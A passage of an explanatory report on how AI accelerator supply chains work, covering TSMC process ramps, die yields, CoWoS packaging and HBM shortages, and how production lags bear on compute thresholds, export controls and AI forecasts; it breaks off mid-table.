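# How chip supply timelines affect AI compute thresholds, export controls and forecasts

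## What are the steps from a new chip process to a working AI computer?

AI companies train and run their models on AI accelerators, chips built for the enormous volume of arithmetic the models need. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) dominate the market. Google designs the TPU and Amazon designs Trainium, largely for their own data centres. None of the three owns a chip factory, so they all rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures other firms' designs, and on three memory makers: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Most finished accelerators go to cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which install them in data centres to use or rent out.

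The speed of these steps limits how much computing power, or compute, exists for AI at any time. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, lists the amount of compute, who owns it and who uses it among the important influences on AI's course. Laws that apply above a set amount of training compute, export controls on chips, and forecasts of AI progress all rest on assumptions about how fast the total supply of compute grows.

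### From a process to a finished wafer

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. TSMC's recent nodes are called N5, N3 and N2, or 5, 3 and 2 nanometres, but these numbers are labels, not measurements of anything on the chip. A newer node mainly fits more transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic, into the same area. TSMC began volume production of N5 in 2020, N3 in 2022 and N2 in the last quarter of 2025.

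Years of development come before that date. Engineers first settle on a baseline, a recipe that produces working transistors. They then raise the yield, the share of chips that work well enough to sell, and test whether the chips last. Risk production follows, with trial runs on a process that is not yet proven. In volume production, the factory makes chips for sale in quantity, though early output can be a small fraction of later output. According to TSMC's annual report for 2025, the N2 node had just entered volume production, a successor, A16, was in preparation for risk production, and A14, the node after that, was still in baseline set-up and early yield work. All three need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

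Chip designers work in parallel. Grunewald and Phenicie explain in *How AI Chips Are Made* that the manufacturer gives the designer a process design kit with the rules for one node, so a design for one node does not simply carry over to another. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer. Google deployed its second TPU 27 months after its first, and the next two at 15-month intervals.

Nvidia's B300 is the example from here on. It made up 63% of Nvidia's accelerator unit sales by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components. The B300 was new in 2025, but its node belongs to the N5 family, which had entered volume production five years earlier.

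TSMC turns Nvidia's finished layout into photomasks, which act as stencils for light. The factory starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light on it in the pattern of the mask. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and other machines etch away the material under the gaps or implant substances that change how it conducts electricity. The factory repeats this cycle layer by layer, first for the transistors and then for the metal wiring above them. Yinug's 2021 article for the US industry association, *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, gives a figure of up to 1,400 steps for a complex process, and a factory time of about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

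### From a wafer to a data centre

The factory's customers want dies, the rectangles of silicon that a saw cuts from each wafer. A logic die, the kind that does the computing, can be at most about 850 square millimetres, and the B300 has two dies close to that limit. A wafer yields dozens of usable dies. Epoch AI assumes that 50% to 85% of dies at advanced nodes pass their tests, with a lower share for larger dies because a larger area is more likely to contain a defect.

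A logic die is of little use without fast memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply it as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of ordinary memory dies stacked vertically. The stacks sit right beside the logic die because the connection needs thousands of very short wires. The B300 has eight stacks around its two logic dies, with 288 gigabytes in total.

TSMC joins the parts using a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It places logic dies and HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them, and mounts the assembly on a base. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes this step as a separate chokepoint because conventional packaging cannot make dense enough connections. A packaging failure is expensive because it also wastes the good logic dies and memory in the package.

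Losses at each stage therefore multiply. The number of logic wafers that a batch of accelerators needs is

wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators per wafer if every die worked × die yield × packaging yield).

Suppose, for illustration, that a wafer holds 60 large dies, enough for 30 accelerators with two dies each. With a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 90%, the wafer yields about 19 working accelerators, so a million accelerators require about 53,000 wafers.

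After final tests, the accelerators go onto circuit boards, the boards into servers and the servers into racks. Nvidia's NVL72 rack links 72 GPUs so closely that they can work almost as one machine. A rack cannot run until it is connected to a network, cooling and a power supply. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on its component data puts the cost of the parts inside the main US designers' accelerators at roughly $53 billion for 2025, excluding networking, storage, cooling, power equipment and the building. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, which summarises Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, puts the power of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025. The chips themselves took 11.8 gigawatts, and everything around them took about one and a half times as much.

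### How long a chip takes once production is running

To infer one quarter's factory output from the next quarter's sales, Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator ships about 10 weeks after its logic wafer is finished and about 8 weeks after packaging starts. The table lists these lags alongside the time it takes to make the wafer.

| Stage in running production | Time | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
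| Fabricating an advanced wafer | 14–20 weeks | Yinug |
| Testing and cutting the wafer | 1–4 weeks | Epoch AI |
| Start of CoWoS packaging to shipment | about 8 weeks (range 6–10) | Epoch AI |
| Finished logic wafer to shipment, including both stages above | about 10 weeks (range 8–14) | Epoch AI |

Fabrication plus the 10-week lag takes 24 to 30 weeks, or roughly six to seven months from blank wafer to shipped accelerator. This is consistent with the range of 12 weeks to more than six months that ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, gives for chips in general.

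The 10-week lag is assumed rather than measured. Epoch AI uses other figures elsewhere, giving 12 weeks for logic in its FAQ and roughly 16 in a separate analysis of supply in 2025. Some of the difference may come from where each count begins, since the 10-week figure starts at a completed wafer. The choice of lag hardly affects annual totals, but it matters for a single quarter. Because a quarter has 13 weeks, a 10-week lag assigns about 77% of the wafers behind a quarter's sales to the previous quarter.

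The lag also covers only the time up to shipment. A chip that Nvidia has sold may sit unused until a rack, a building or a grid connection is ready, and a finished chip may not sell immediately. Epoch AI notes that Reuters reported about 700,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025.

These delays all occur in an established supply chain. Bringing a new process or factory into use takes far longer. TSMC was producing N3 chips in volume in 2022, but Nvidia did not start shipping Rubin, its accelerator generation built on a version of N3, until 2026.

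### How to count compute

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run is measured in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* estimates that training GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, is rated at 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format. At full rated speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 25 days to complete a run of GPT-4's size. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

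Accelerators differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e) by multiplying the number of chips by the chip's rated speed relative to an H100. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100e, or nearly four H100e per chip.

H100e counts only arithmetic speed and ignores memory, networking and software, which often decide how much work a chip gets through. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reported an attempt by Epoch AI to measure something closer to actual use. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the rated 8-bit speed of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6 times, while their estimated capacity to serve AI agents, which work through long tasks with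 a great deal of text in memory, grew 4.6 times. The capacity figure is also a modelled estimate, and in a check on one real AI model, an Nvidia GB300 reached only about half of the predicted throughput. H100e remains the usual unit for measuring supply, but it can understate what a new generation of chips adds for some kinds of work.

### Yearly production and the compute stock

Arguments about chip supply involve both yearly production, which is the compute that new chips add in a year, and the compute stock, which is all the compute in use at a given time, including older chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the data to January 8, 2026. That total counts chips sold or delivered, so it is an upper estimate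 of the stock in use.

A late chip generation slows additions to the stock of AI compute but doesn't remove what is already installed. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock tripled in 2025, so two thirds of the compute at the end of the year had been added during that year. If additions had been a quarter smaller, the stock would have grown to 2.5 times its starting size instead of 3 times, leaving it one sixth smaller. In general, when the stock multiplies by *g* in a year, cutting that year's additions by a fraction *f* lowers the year-end stock by a fraction *f* × (1 − 1/*g*).

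The existing stock of chips softens a supply shortfall only a little, though, because most of the stock is new. Epoch AI points out that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of it even if no chip ever wore out. If shipments triple each year, that share is eight ninths, so a two-year shortfall in shipments would shrink the stock by almost the same percentage.

When a new generation of chips is late, factories can usually keep making the older one, so the buyer loses only the improvement. Google's TPUs give an idea of the size of that loss. The number shipped through Broadcom, Google's partner for these chips, rose by about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, while Epoch AI found that their total compute doubled because of a shift towards more powerful models. With the old mix of models, compute would have risen by only about 65%.

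Across all chip designers, the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but cannot distinguish them from noise or from a lull between chip generations. A lull is possible because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation, by the end of the fiscal quarter that closed in July 2026.

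### Three things that depend on the chain

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement places duties on a model's developer. The amount stays fixed until someone amends it, but the number of developers who can reach it changes with chip supply. A training run of GPT-4's size would take 25 days on 10,000 H100s and two and a half days on 100,000. Construction Physics describes a typical AI data centre as holding the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s.

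Export controls deny a country access to part of the supply chain. US rules restrict China's access to HBM and advanced lithography machines, which Epoch AI observes affects both how many accelerators Chinese firms can make and how fast each one is. Because chips take weeks to finish after their logic wafers are made, a new rule can also affect chips already in production. When the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025, the rule affected some 600,000 to 700,000 units that Nvidia had already made or was finishing. Epoch AI estimates that the last logic wafers for these units had left the factory around February.

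Forecasts of AI capabilities rely on compute because models have so far improved as developers used more of it for training. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, August 2026) reported that the world had about 20 million AI chips and was on pace for about 200 million by the end of 2028. Such a projection holds only if wafers, memory, packaging, buildings and electricity all keep up, but it need not fail because one new node is late. An Epoch AI analysis cited by Grunewald and Phenicie attributes about 40% of past growth in training compute to more chips, 33% to longer training runs and only about 27% to better chips.

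## Why do new processes take years to supply large AI chips?

It takes more than five years to develop a leading process and its products, prepare the factories and reach high volume, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Chief executive C.C. Wei said this takes five to seven years for A14, which TSMC plans to produce in volume from 2028.

Much of the delay comes before volume production starts. After it starts, phone chips usually reach customers within a year, while large AI accelerators on the last two node families took two and a half to nearly four years. Defects explain part of this gap because they spoil a larger share of large dies than of small ones. Design schedules, cost and competition for factory capacity explain much of the rest.

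### Die size and defects

A fatal defect is a flaw, such as a stray particle or a broken wire, that stops a die from working. Let D be the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A the area of the die. Now divide the die into n tiny patches, each with a probability of A × D ÷ n of containing a defect. If defects land at random and independently of one another, the probability that every patch is clean is (1 − A × D ÷ n)ⁿ. As the patches shrink, this approaches the simple yield formula:

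Y = exp(−A × D).

The average number of defects per die is the die's area (A) times the defect density (D). A large AI die covers roughly 8 cm² and a phone processor roughly 1 cm², so at the same defect density the AI die has about eight times as many defects on average.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone die | Yield of an 8 cm² AI die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
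| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

When defect density falls from 0.4 to 0.1, a wafer yields 35% more good phone dies but 11 times as many good AI dies. A process can therefore be profitable for phone chips while nearly all the AI dies made on it are scrap.

Reducing defects also lowers the cost of large AI dies much more than that of phone dies. A wafer with room for 60 large AI dies yields two or three good ones at 0.4 defects per square centimeter and 27 at 0.1. If the wafer cost $30,000, the silicon for each good AI die would cost about $12,000 at the higher defect density and $1,100 at the lower. The same wafer has room for about 640 phone dies, and the cost of each good one would fall only from about $70 to $52.

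### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula underestimates the yield of large dies, especially on a young process, because real defects cluster, for instance along a scratch or where one machine processes the edge of the wafer poorly. When several defects hit the same die, more of the other dies survive. Engineers often use a modified formula, Y = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α), in which a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α = 2, the yield of the 8 cm² die rises from 4% to 15% at a density of 0.4 defects per cm², and from 45% to 51% at 0.1.

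Designers can also include spare processing blocks. An AI accelerator consists largely of copies of the same block, and a die with a few faulty copies still works if the manufacturer switches them off. The full H100 die has 144 of these blocks, and Nvidia enables 132 in its main server version. If half the area of an 8 cm² die consisted of blocks with ample spares, only defects in the other half would make the die unusable. The yield would be 20% at 0.4 defects per cm² and 67% at 0.1.

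A third way to save silicon is to join smaller dies in one package. Four dies of 2 cm² have the same total area as one of 8 cm², and each yields 45% at a density of 0.4 defects per cm². The benefit depends on testing the dies before assembly. If the packager joined four untested dies, all four would work only 4% of the time, the same yield as the single large die. With testing, the packager discards only the bad dies and can use 45% of the silicon.

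Splitting a die uses some area for the connections, and the assembly can fail. Assembly losses now seem to be small. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026), an article for a Taiwanese investment weekly, reports yields of at least 98% for CoWoS packages whose interposer is 5.5 times the area a lithography machine can expose at once.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, relies heavily on this method, dividing the computing circuits of its MI350 accelerator among eight dies. Nvidia's B300 gains less from it because each of its two dies is still close to the maximum size.

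TSMC does not publish yields for its customers' chips, so outsiders have to assume a yield and calculate the defect density it implies. Epoch AI assumes yields of at least 50% for advanced nodes. Under the simple formula, an 8 cm² die reaches 50% when defect density falls to about 0.09 defects per cm². With spares for half its area, it reaches 50% at about 0.17, so spare blocks can let a large chip reach the same yield earlier, at about twice the defect density.

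### How a factory reduces defects

Engineers test the dies on each wafer to find out what goes wrong. They look for failures that share a layer or a position on the wafer, trace them to a machine or a process step, and adjust that machine or step. They then process more wafers to see whether the change worked. Processing more wafers also reveals rarer faults.

If each doubling of the total number of wafers produced reduced defect density by a fifth, getting from 0.4 to 0.1 would take a little over six doublings, or about 70 times as many wafers. Progress also takes time because an advanced wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in the factory, so engineers refining an early step can complete only about three full production cycles a year. They save some time by running experiments in parallel and testing partly finished wafers.

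TSMC starts this work on blocks of test memory, whose regular pattern makes faults easy to locate. Before volume production of N2 began, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (2025) reported an average yield of over 90% for the process's 256-megabit test blocks. By July 2026, A14's yield on blocks of the same capacity was close to 90%, about two years before its expected volume production.

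A process can have high yields on test memory and still be years from making large AI chips cheaply, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If a test memory block covered 0.1 cm², a 90% yield would imply about one defect per square centimetre. At that defect density, the simple formula would give an 8 cm² die a yield of about 0.02%. The conversion is crude, because memory packs its transistors more tightly than logic and usually has its own spares.

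Phone chips suit the early period because they are small and phone makers order them in huge numbers every year. Those orders bring in revenue and supply the wafers that engineers learn from. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* notes that TSMC normally starts a node with mobile and small consumer designs. N3 followed that pattern. heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*, on 2025 results, names Apple and the phone-chip designer MediaTek as N3 customers, while Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, still belonged to the N5 family.

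TSMC prefers to start its newest node in Taiwan because production has to work closely with research and development, according to its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The first ramp of a new process is slow, but once the process is mature, a later factory can copy much of what was learned. TSMC's first Arizona factory entered high-volume production in late 2024 on an established process, and Wei said in January 2026 that its defect density was almost equal to Taiwan's.

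### The first year of N2

TSMC's N2 process entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025 at two sites in Taiwan, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, "with good yield", according to the company's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). N2 uses a new kind of transistor, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on all sides.

Unlike earlier ramps, N2's begins with phone chips and larger AI and server designs together. TSMC is making them in new factories, and Tom's Hardware expects this combination to add complexity. Customers finished twice as many designs for N2 in its first year as they had for N5 at the same stage, and about four times as many in the second year. One of these designs is AMD's Venice, a server processor.

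TSMC planned to ramp up five N2 factories during 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion, targets record five-fab ramp in 2026* (2026), which relays a Chinese outlet's account of a TSMC event. TSMC also claimed, according to the report, that N2's yield improved faster than N3's had. The report gives no defect densities, so readers cannot tell from this claim what fraction of 8 cm² dies would work.

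TSMC's revenue is a more reliable measure of the ramp. The table lists each node family's share of wafer revenue. The third-quarter figures come from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* and match those in Toyo Keizai (2026). The earlier figures come from TSMC's earnings calls.

| Quarter | N2 | N3 | N5 family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | not listed | 28% | 35% |
| Q1 2026 | not listed | 25% | 36% |
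| Q2 2026 | 3% | 30% | 33% |
| Q3 2026 | 8% | 33% | 28% |

In the first full quarter after N2 production officially started, N2's share of TSMC's wafer revenue was too small to appear. TSMC put all advanced nodes at 74%, and the older advanced nodes alone added up to that figure. Most N2 wafers were still inside the factories. TSMC's inventory rose from 74 days at the end of 2025 to 87 days by mid-2026, and TSMC gave the N2 ramp as the main reason for the latest increase.

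Even 8% overstates N2's share of production, because wafers on the newest nodes cost far more than those on older nodes. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) reports that N2 and N3 made up a relatively small part of the 4.476 million wafers TSMC shipped in the third quarter.

TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, cites an analyst figure of 150,000 N3 wafers started per month in the first half of 2026. Most of those would have shipped by the third quarter, when N2 earned about a quarter as much revenue as N3. If an N2 wafer costs at least as much as an N3 wafer, then by this rough estimate TSMC shipped no more than about 36,000 N2 wafers a month, or less than 3% of its total wafer shipments.

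Forecasts of capacity are much higher. *TSMC and the Race for 2nm Capacity* (Nenni, 2026) collects unattributed industry estimates of 80,000 to 100,000 N2 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with some as high as 140,000, and about 200,000 by 2028. TSMC has given only a growth rate. Wei said in October 2026 that N2 capacity would more than double in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* applies the statement to the whole N2 family, which includes A16, and 周 describes it as a doubling of annual capacity. N2 capacity was very low at the start of 2026, so the year's total will be well below twelve times the December rate. Wei's statement is therefore compatible with the estimate of 200,000 wafers a month by 2028.

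If AI chips used all of a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month, the factories would supply about 14.6 million accelerators a year, assuming 60 large dies per wafer, a die yield of 45%, two dies per accelerator and a packaging yield of 90%. That is about two and a half times the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. At a die yield of 4%, the same factories would supply 1.3 million. A capacity forecast for N2 is therefore of little use for predicting AI compute without estimates of the yield and of how many wafers will go to phones and server processors.

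### From volume production to AI accelerators

The dates for TSMC's processes come from the company's statements, and most of the accelerator dates come from the designers' announcements. Dates marked "Plan" are targets that TSMC, AMD or Nvidia have announced.

| Process | Start of volume production | Accelerator | First shipments | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 family | First half of 2020 | Nvidia H100 | October 2022 | About 2½ years |
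| N3 | Q4 2022 | AMD MI350 | Mid-2025 | About 2½ years |
| N3 | Q4 2022 | Amazon Trainium3 | December 2025 | About 3 years |
| N3 | Q4 2022 | Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 3½ to 4 years |
| N2 | Q4 2025 | AMD MI455X | Plan: second half of 2026 | 6 to 15 months, if on plan |
| A16 | Plan: second half of 2026 | Nvidia Feynman | Plan: 2028 | 1 to 2½ years, if on plan |

Amazon does not sell Trainium3 as a chip, so its date is the month when cloud customers could first rent it. Feynman's place in the table is the least certain because the link between that chip and A16 comes from press reports.

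The lags also depend on where the count starts, because accelerators often use a later variant of a node. TSMC's annual report for 2025 implies that N3P, the N3 variant AMD chose for the MI350, entered volume production in 2024. The MI350 therefore took about a year counting from N3P, compared with two and a half years counting from the first N3 production. Counting from N3 is the better guide to learning, since N3P benefited from earlier N3 production, while counting from N3P is closer to how long AMD waited once its chosen variant was available.

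If the MI455X arrives on schedule, N2 will have supplied a large accelerator much sooner than N5 or N3 did. AMD makes this easier by combining N2 dies with N3 dies, which reduces the amount of silicon it needs from the new process. One early product would not prove that N2 can supply large dies in quantity.

### How much of the delay comes from yield?

No public data show how many months each cause added to these lags, but comparing the N3 chips partly separates the causes. AMD shipped the MI350 more than a year before Nvidia shipped Rubin, and Amazon followed AMD with Trainium3. So by mid-2025, N3 could produce accelerators at a yield that AMD found acceptable. Poor yield may still have delayed Nvidia somewhat because its dies are larger than AMD's, but it is unlikely to account for the whole extra year.

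Design schedules better explain that year. TSMC estimates that customers need two to three years to learn to use an advanced process fully, and another one to two years to ramp up an approved product. A designer who waited for proof of good yields before starting would be three to five years behind the process, even if yields were excellent from the first day.

Nvidia has also released its new architectures about two years apart, with the H100 in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. After it chose the N5 family for Blackwell, its next regular chance to use N3 was Rubin, which then had memory problems unrelated to the N3 process.

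A16 may become the clearest case of a delay caused by customers' schedules. TSMC expects to be ready for production in the second half of 2026, but volume will depend on customers' product cycles, according to 周. Wei expects some AI accelerators, but not phones, to use A16, so phone chips would not fill the factories early. But A16 shares N2's design rules and much of its technology, so TSMC will already have removed many of its defects while making N2 phone chips. If Feynman is the first big user, A16 could be ready a year or more before it adds much to AI compute.

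Cost gives designers another reason to wait. TSMC says N2 capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of N3 capacity. It expected the N2 ramp to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. N3 was due to reach TSMC's average margin only in that half-year, nearly four years after production started. These margins reflect the cost of new machines as well as yield, so they don't measure defects directly.

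For the higher price, the buyer gets a modest gain in transistor density and a large saving in power. Compared with N3E, an improved version of N3, Tom's Hardware lists 15% more transistors per unit of area for N2 and either 10% to 15% more speed or 25% to 30% less power. A small rise in defect density can cancel out the extra transistors. For an 8 cm² die, the simple formula gives a yield of 45% at a defect density of 0.10 but 38% at 0.12, which is enough to offset the 15% gain. The power saving remains, and it may justify the higher price for a company whose data centres are short of electricity.

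The evidence on capacity is mixed. Apple reportedly took more than half of early N2 capacity, and TSMC reportedly sold out for 2026. Nenni dismisses these reports, among others, as nonsense from people who do not understand wafer agreements. The contracts are private, so neither side can offer much evidence. TSMC denies favouring any customer but agrees that capacity is very tight. It is also dividing leading-edge wafers among GPUs, custom accelerators and server processors, which are in growing demand for running AI agents.

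The case that early customers affected how much capacity was left for AI chips is stronger for N3. TSMC traditionally did not add capacity to a node once it had reached its target, and AI companies placed their large N3 orders late. Orders from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are expected to raise N3 production from 150,000 to 180,000 wafers a month by early in the fourth quarter of 2026. TSMC is now building new N3 factories. In the meantime it is converting N5 machines to N3, which speeds up production of Rubin and other N3 chips but reduces capacity on N5, which still makes Blackwell.

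## Which part of an AI chip is in shortest supply?

Memory has been the scarcest part of an AI chip since 2025. Before that, a shortage of CoWoS packaging limited production, and in 2026 N3 logic wafers also ran short. An accelerator needs all three, so extra logic wafers don't increase production if there is no memory to go with them.

### The smallest-input rule

Let W be a year's supply of logic wafers, P the supply of packaging capacity and M the supply of HBM. Let w, p and m be the amounts that one working accelerator uses up, including losses. Then

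output = the smallest of W ÷ w, P ÷ p and M ÷ m.

The input with the smallest quotient is the binding constraint. More of either other input leaves output unchanged.

Epoch AI estimates the world's supply of each input during the months when manufacturers were using it to make 2025's accelerators. The estimates are 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers, 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers and $31.6 billion of HBM. A CoWoS wafer is a 300 mm disc on which TSMC assembles many packages.

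Suppose all of this had gone into Nvidia's B300. As in the earlier example, assume that a logic wafer holds 60 large dies, 70% of dies work and 90% of packages work. About 16 B300 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer, judging by the area of each package's two dies and eight memory stacks. Assume also that memory costs $15 per gigabyte, the top of Epoch AI's range for an older type of HBM.

| Input | Supply | Used per working B300 | B300s the supply allows |
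|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 3.35 million | 0.053 wafers | 63 million |
| CoWoS wafers | 600,000 | 0.069 wafers | 8.6 million |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | $4,800 | 6.6 million |

Memory limits output here to 6.6 million chips, so doubling packaging capacity alone would add nothing. A 20% increase in memory would raise output by 20%, but a 50% increase would raise it by only about 30%, because there is only enough packaging capacity for 8.6 million chips. The finding that memory runs out first does not depend much on the assumed memory price, since packaging would run out first only if memory cost less than about $11.50 per gigabyte.

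The figure of 63 million for logic is unrealistic because phones and PCs use most logic wafers. But AI companies would need only about a tenth of those wafers to make enough logic for the available memory.

The part in shortest supply depends on the chip's design. Nvidia's older H100 has one large die and 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with the B300's two dies and 288 gigabytes. About 28 H100 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer. With the same supplies and a packaging yield of 97%, there would be enough memory for about 25 million H100s but enough packaging for only 16 million. Switching from H100s to B300s can therefore move the shortage from packaging to memory even if no supplier changes its output.

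### How losses multiply in the package

A B300 package joins ten large parts: two logic dies and eight memory stacks. If each part attaches successfully 99% of the time and failures are independent, the share of good packages is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. At 98% per part, it falls to 82%. TSMC reportedly achieves a 98% yield on large packages, which would require each of ten attachments to succeed 99.8% of the time.

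Each failed package wastes two good logic dies and about $4,300 of HBM at the assumed memory price. A lower packaging yield therefore raises w, p and m together. If the yield fell from 90% to 80%, output would fall by a ninth, whichever input was scarcest.

Epoch AI assumes yields of 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S, the older form of the process. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a newer form, CoWoS-L, which started with lower yields. A change to the masks fixed the main problem by late 2024, but Epoch AI still assumes somewhat lower yields for CoWoS-L because it is newer and more complex.

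### How much of each input do AI chips use?

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and over 90% of its HBM by value, according to Epoch AI. The four companies used only about 12% of advanced logic dies (those made on N5 to N3 nodes).

To estimate what the four companies used, Epoch AI first uses company accounts and estimated prices to work out the number of each chip sold. For Nvidia and AMD, it adds chips and parts in stock. It then multiplies the number of chips by the wafers, packaging and memory each one needs, allowing for yields.

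Epoch AI estimates the supply of each input differently. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue by an estimated wafer price. N3 revenue of $8 billion in the last quarter of 2025, at $20,000 per wafer, implies about 400,000 wafers. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's advanced capacity, so the global figure is about 445,000. For memory, Epoch AI uses Micron's statement that the HBM market was worth about $35 billion in 2025. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end figures. It then repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values for prices, yields and lags, and reports the median.

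In Epoch AI's more detailed quarterly data, the shares for 2025 are about 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. The two versions assume different production lags and treat unfinished chips differently. Outside estimates are mostly close to Epoch AI's. For example, JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 187,000.

AI companies' high share of HBM and CoWoS use does not prove a shortage, because manufacturers make both almost entirely for AI chips, and AI companies would account for most of the use even if some factories stood idle. Better evidence is that SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for 2025, and that TSMC's chief executive repeatedly said CoWoS was sold out through 2025 and into 2026.

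Logic wafers were also in heavy use, but AI companies could get more of them by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. Epoch AI therefore calls logic a softer constraint in those years. AI companies had few other buyers of HBM to outbid, so they had to wait for new capacity.

### From packaging to memory

The four companies' share of each input changed quickly between late 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

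| Quarter | Share of CoWoS | Share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The packaging shortage eased because TSMC expanded capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. CoWoS-L, the form Blackwell needs, stayed scarce for longer than CoWoS-S.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarcer even though the HBM market roughly doubled in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion. Nvidia's use nearly tripled, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, as it moved to chips with more memory. US export restrictions partly offset this by cutting off most Chinese buyers from December 2024, which left more HBM for American companies. By 2025, HBM made up about 60% of what the four companies spent on chip components.

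The 97% for the last quarter of 2025 is less certain than the yearly figure, because Nvidia ended the year with a large stock of parts and Epoch AI has to guess how much of it was memory and when Nvidia bought it. Some of the memory counted in that quarter was probably meant for later chips.

### Memory and N3 wafers in 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the memory shortage would probably last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and for the lithography machines.

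Nvidia's spending commitments also suggest that memory is in short supply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that the company's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October 2026. Nvidia attributed the increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. Long contracts also protect a buyer against rising prices, so the total does not measure the shortage. But Nvidia would have less reason to commit so much money years ahead if it expected memory to be plentiful.

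By the third quarter of 2026, N3 and N2 wafers were in short supply as well as CoWoS (Chen, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, 2026). Several large accelerators, including Rubin and Google's seventh-generation TPU, all needed N3 wafers by then.

The N3 shortage comes from many products needing N3 at the same time, with Apple's chips among the largest users. Rubin alone doesn't explain it, because a million two-die accelerators need 53,000 wafers, roughly a third of one month's N3 production in early 2026. At a die yield of 45%, they would need about 82,000, just over half a month's production.

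Several inputs can be short at the same time because each company has its own contracts. The smallest-input rule applies to what each company can buy. One designer may have enough memory but too few N3 wafers, while another has enough wafers but too little memory. TSMC's allocation decisions therefore affect which companies can build chips and how many. Chen's supply-chain sources said that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, but that Amazon had recently gained more N3 wafers for its own AI chips.

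### Packaging capacity, testing and new machines

Most forecasts of packaging capacity come from analysts and unnamed people in the supply chain. The table separates these forecasts from what TSMC has said publicly. Its figures come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, except those attributed to Epoch AI.

| Subject | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
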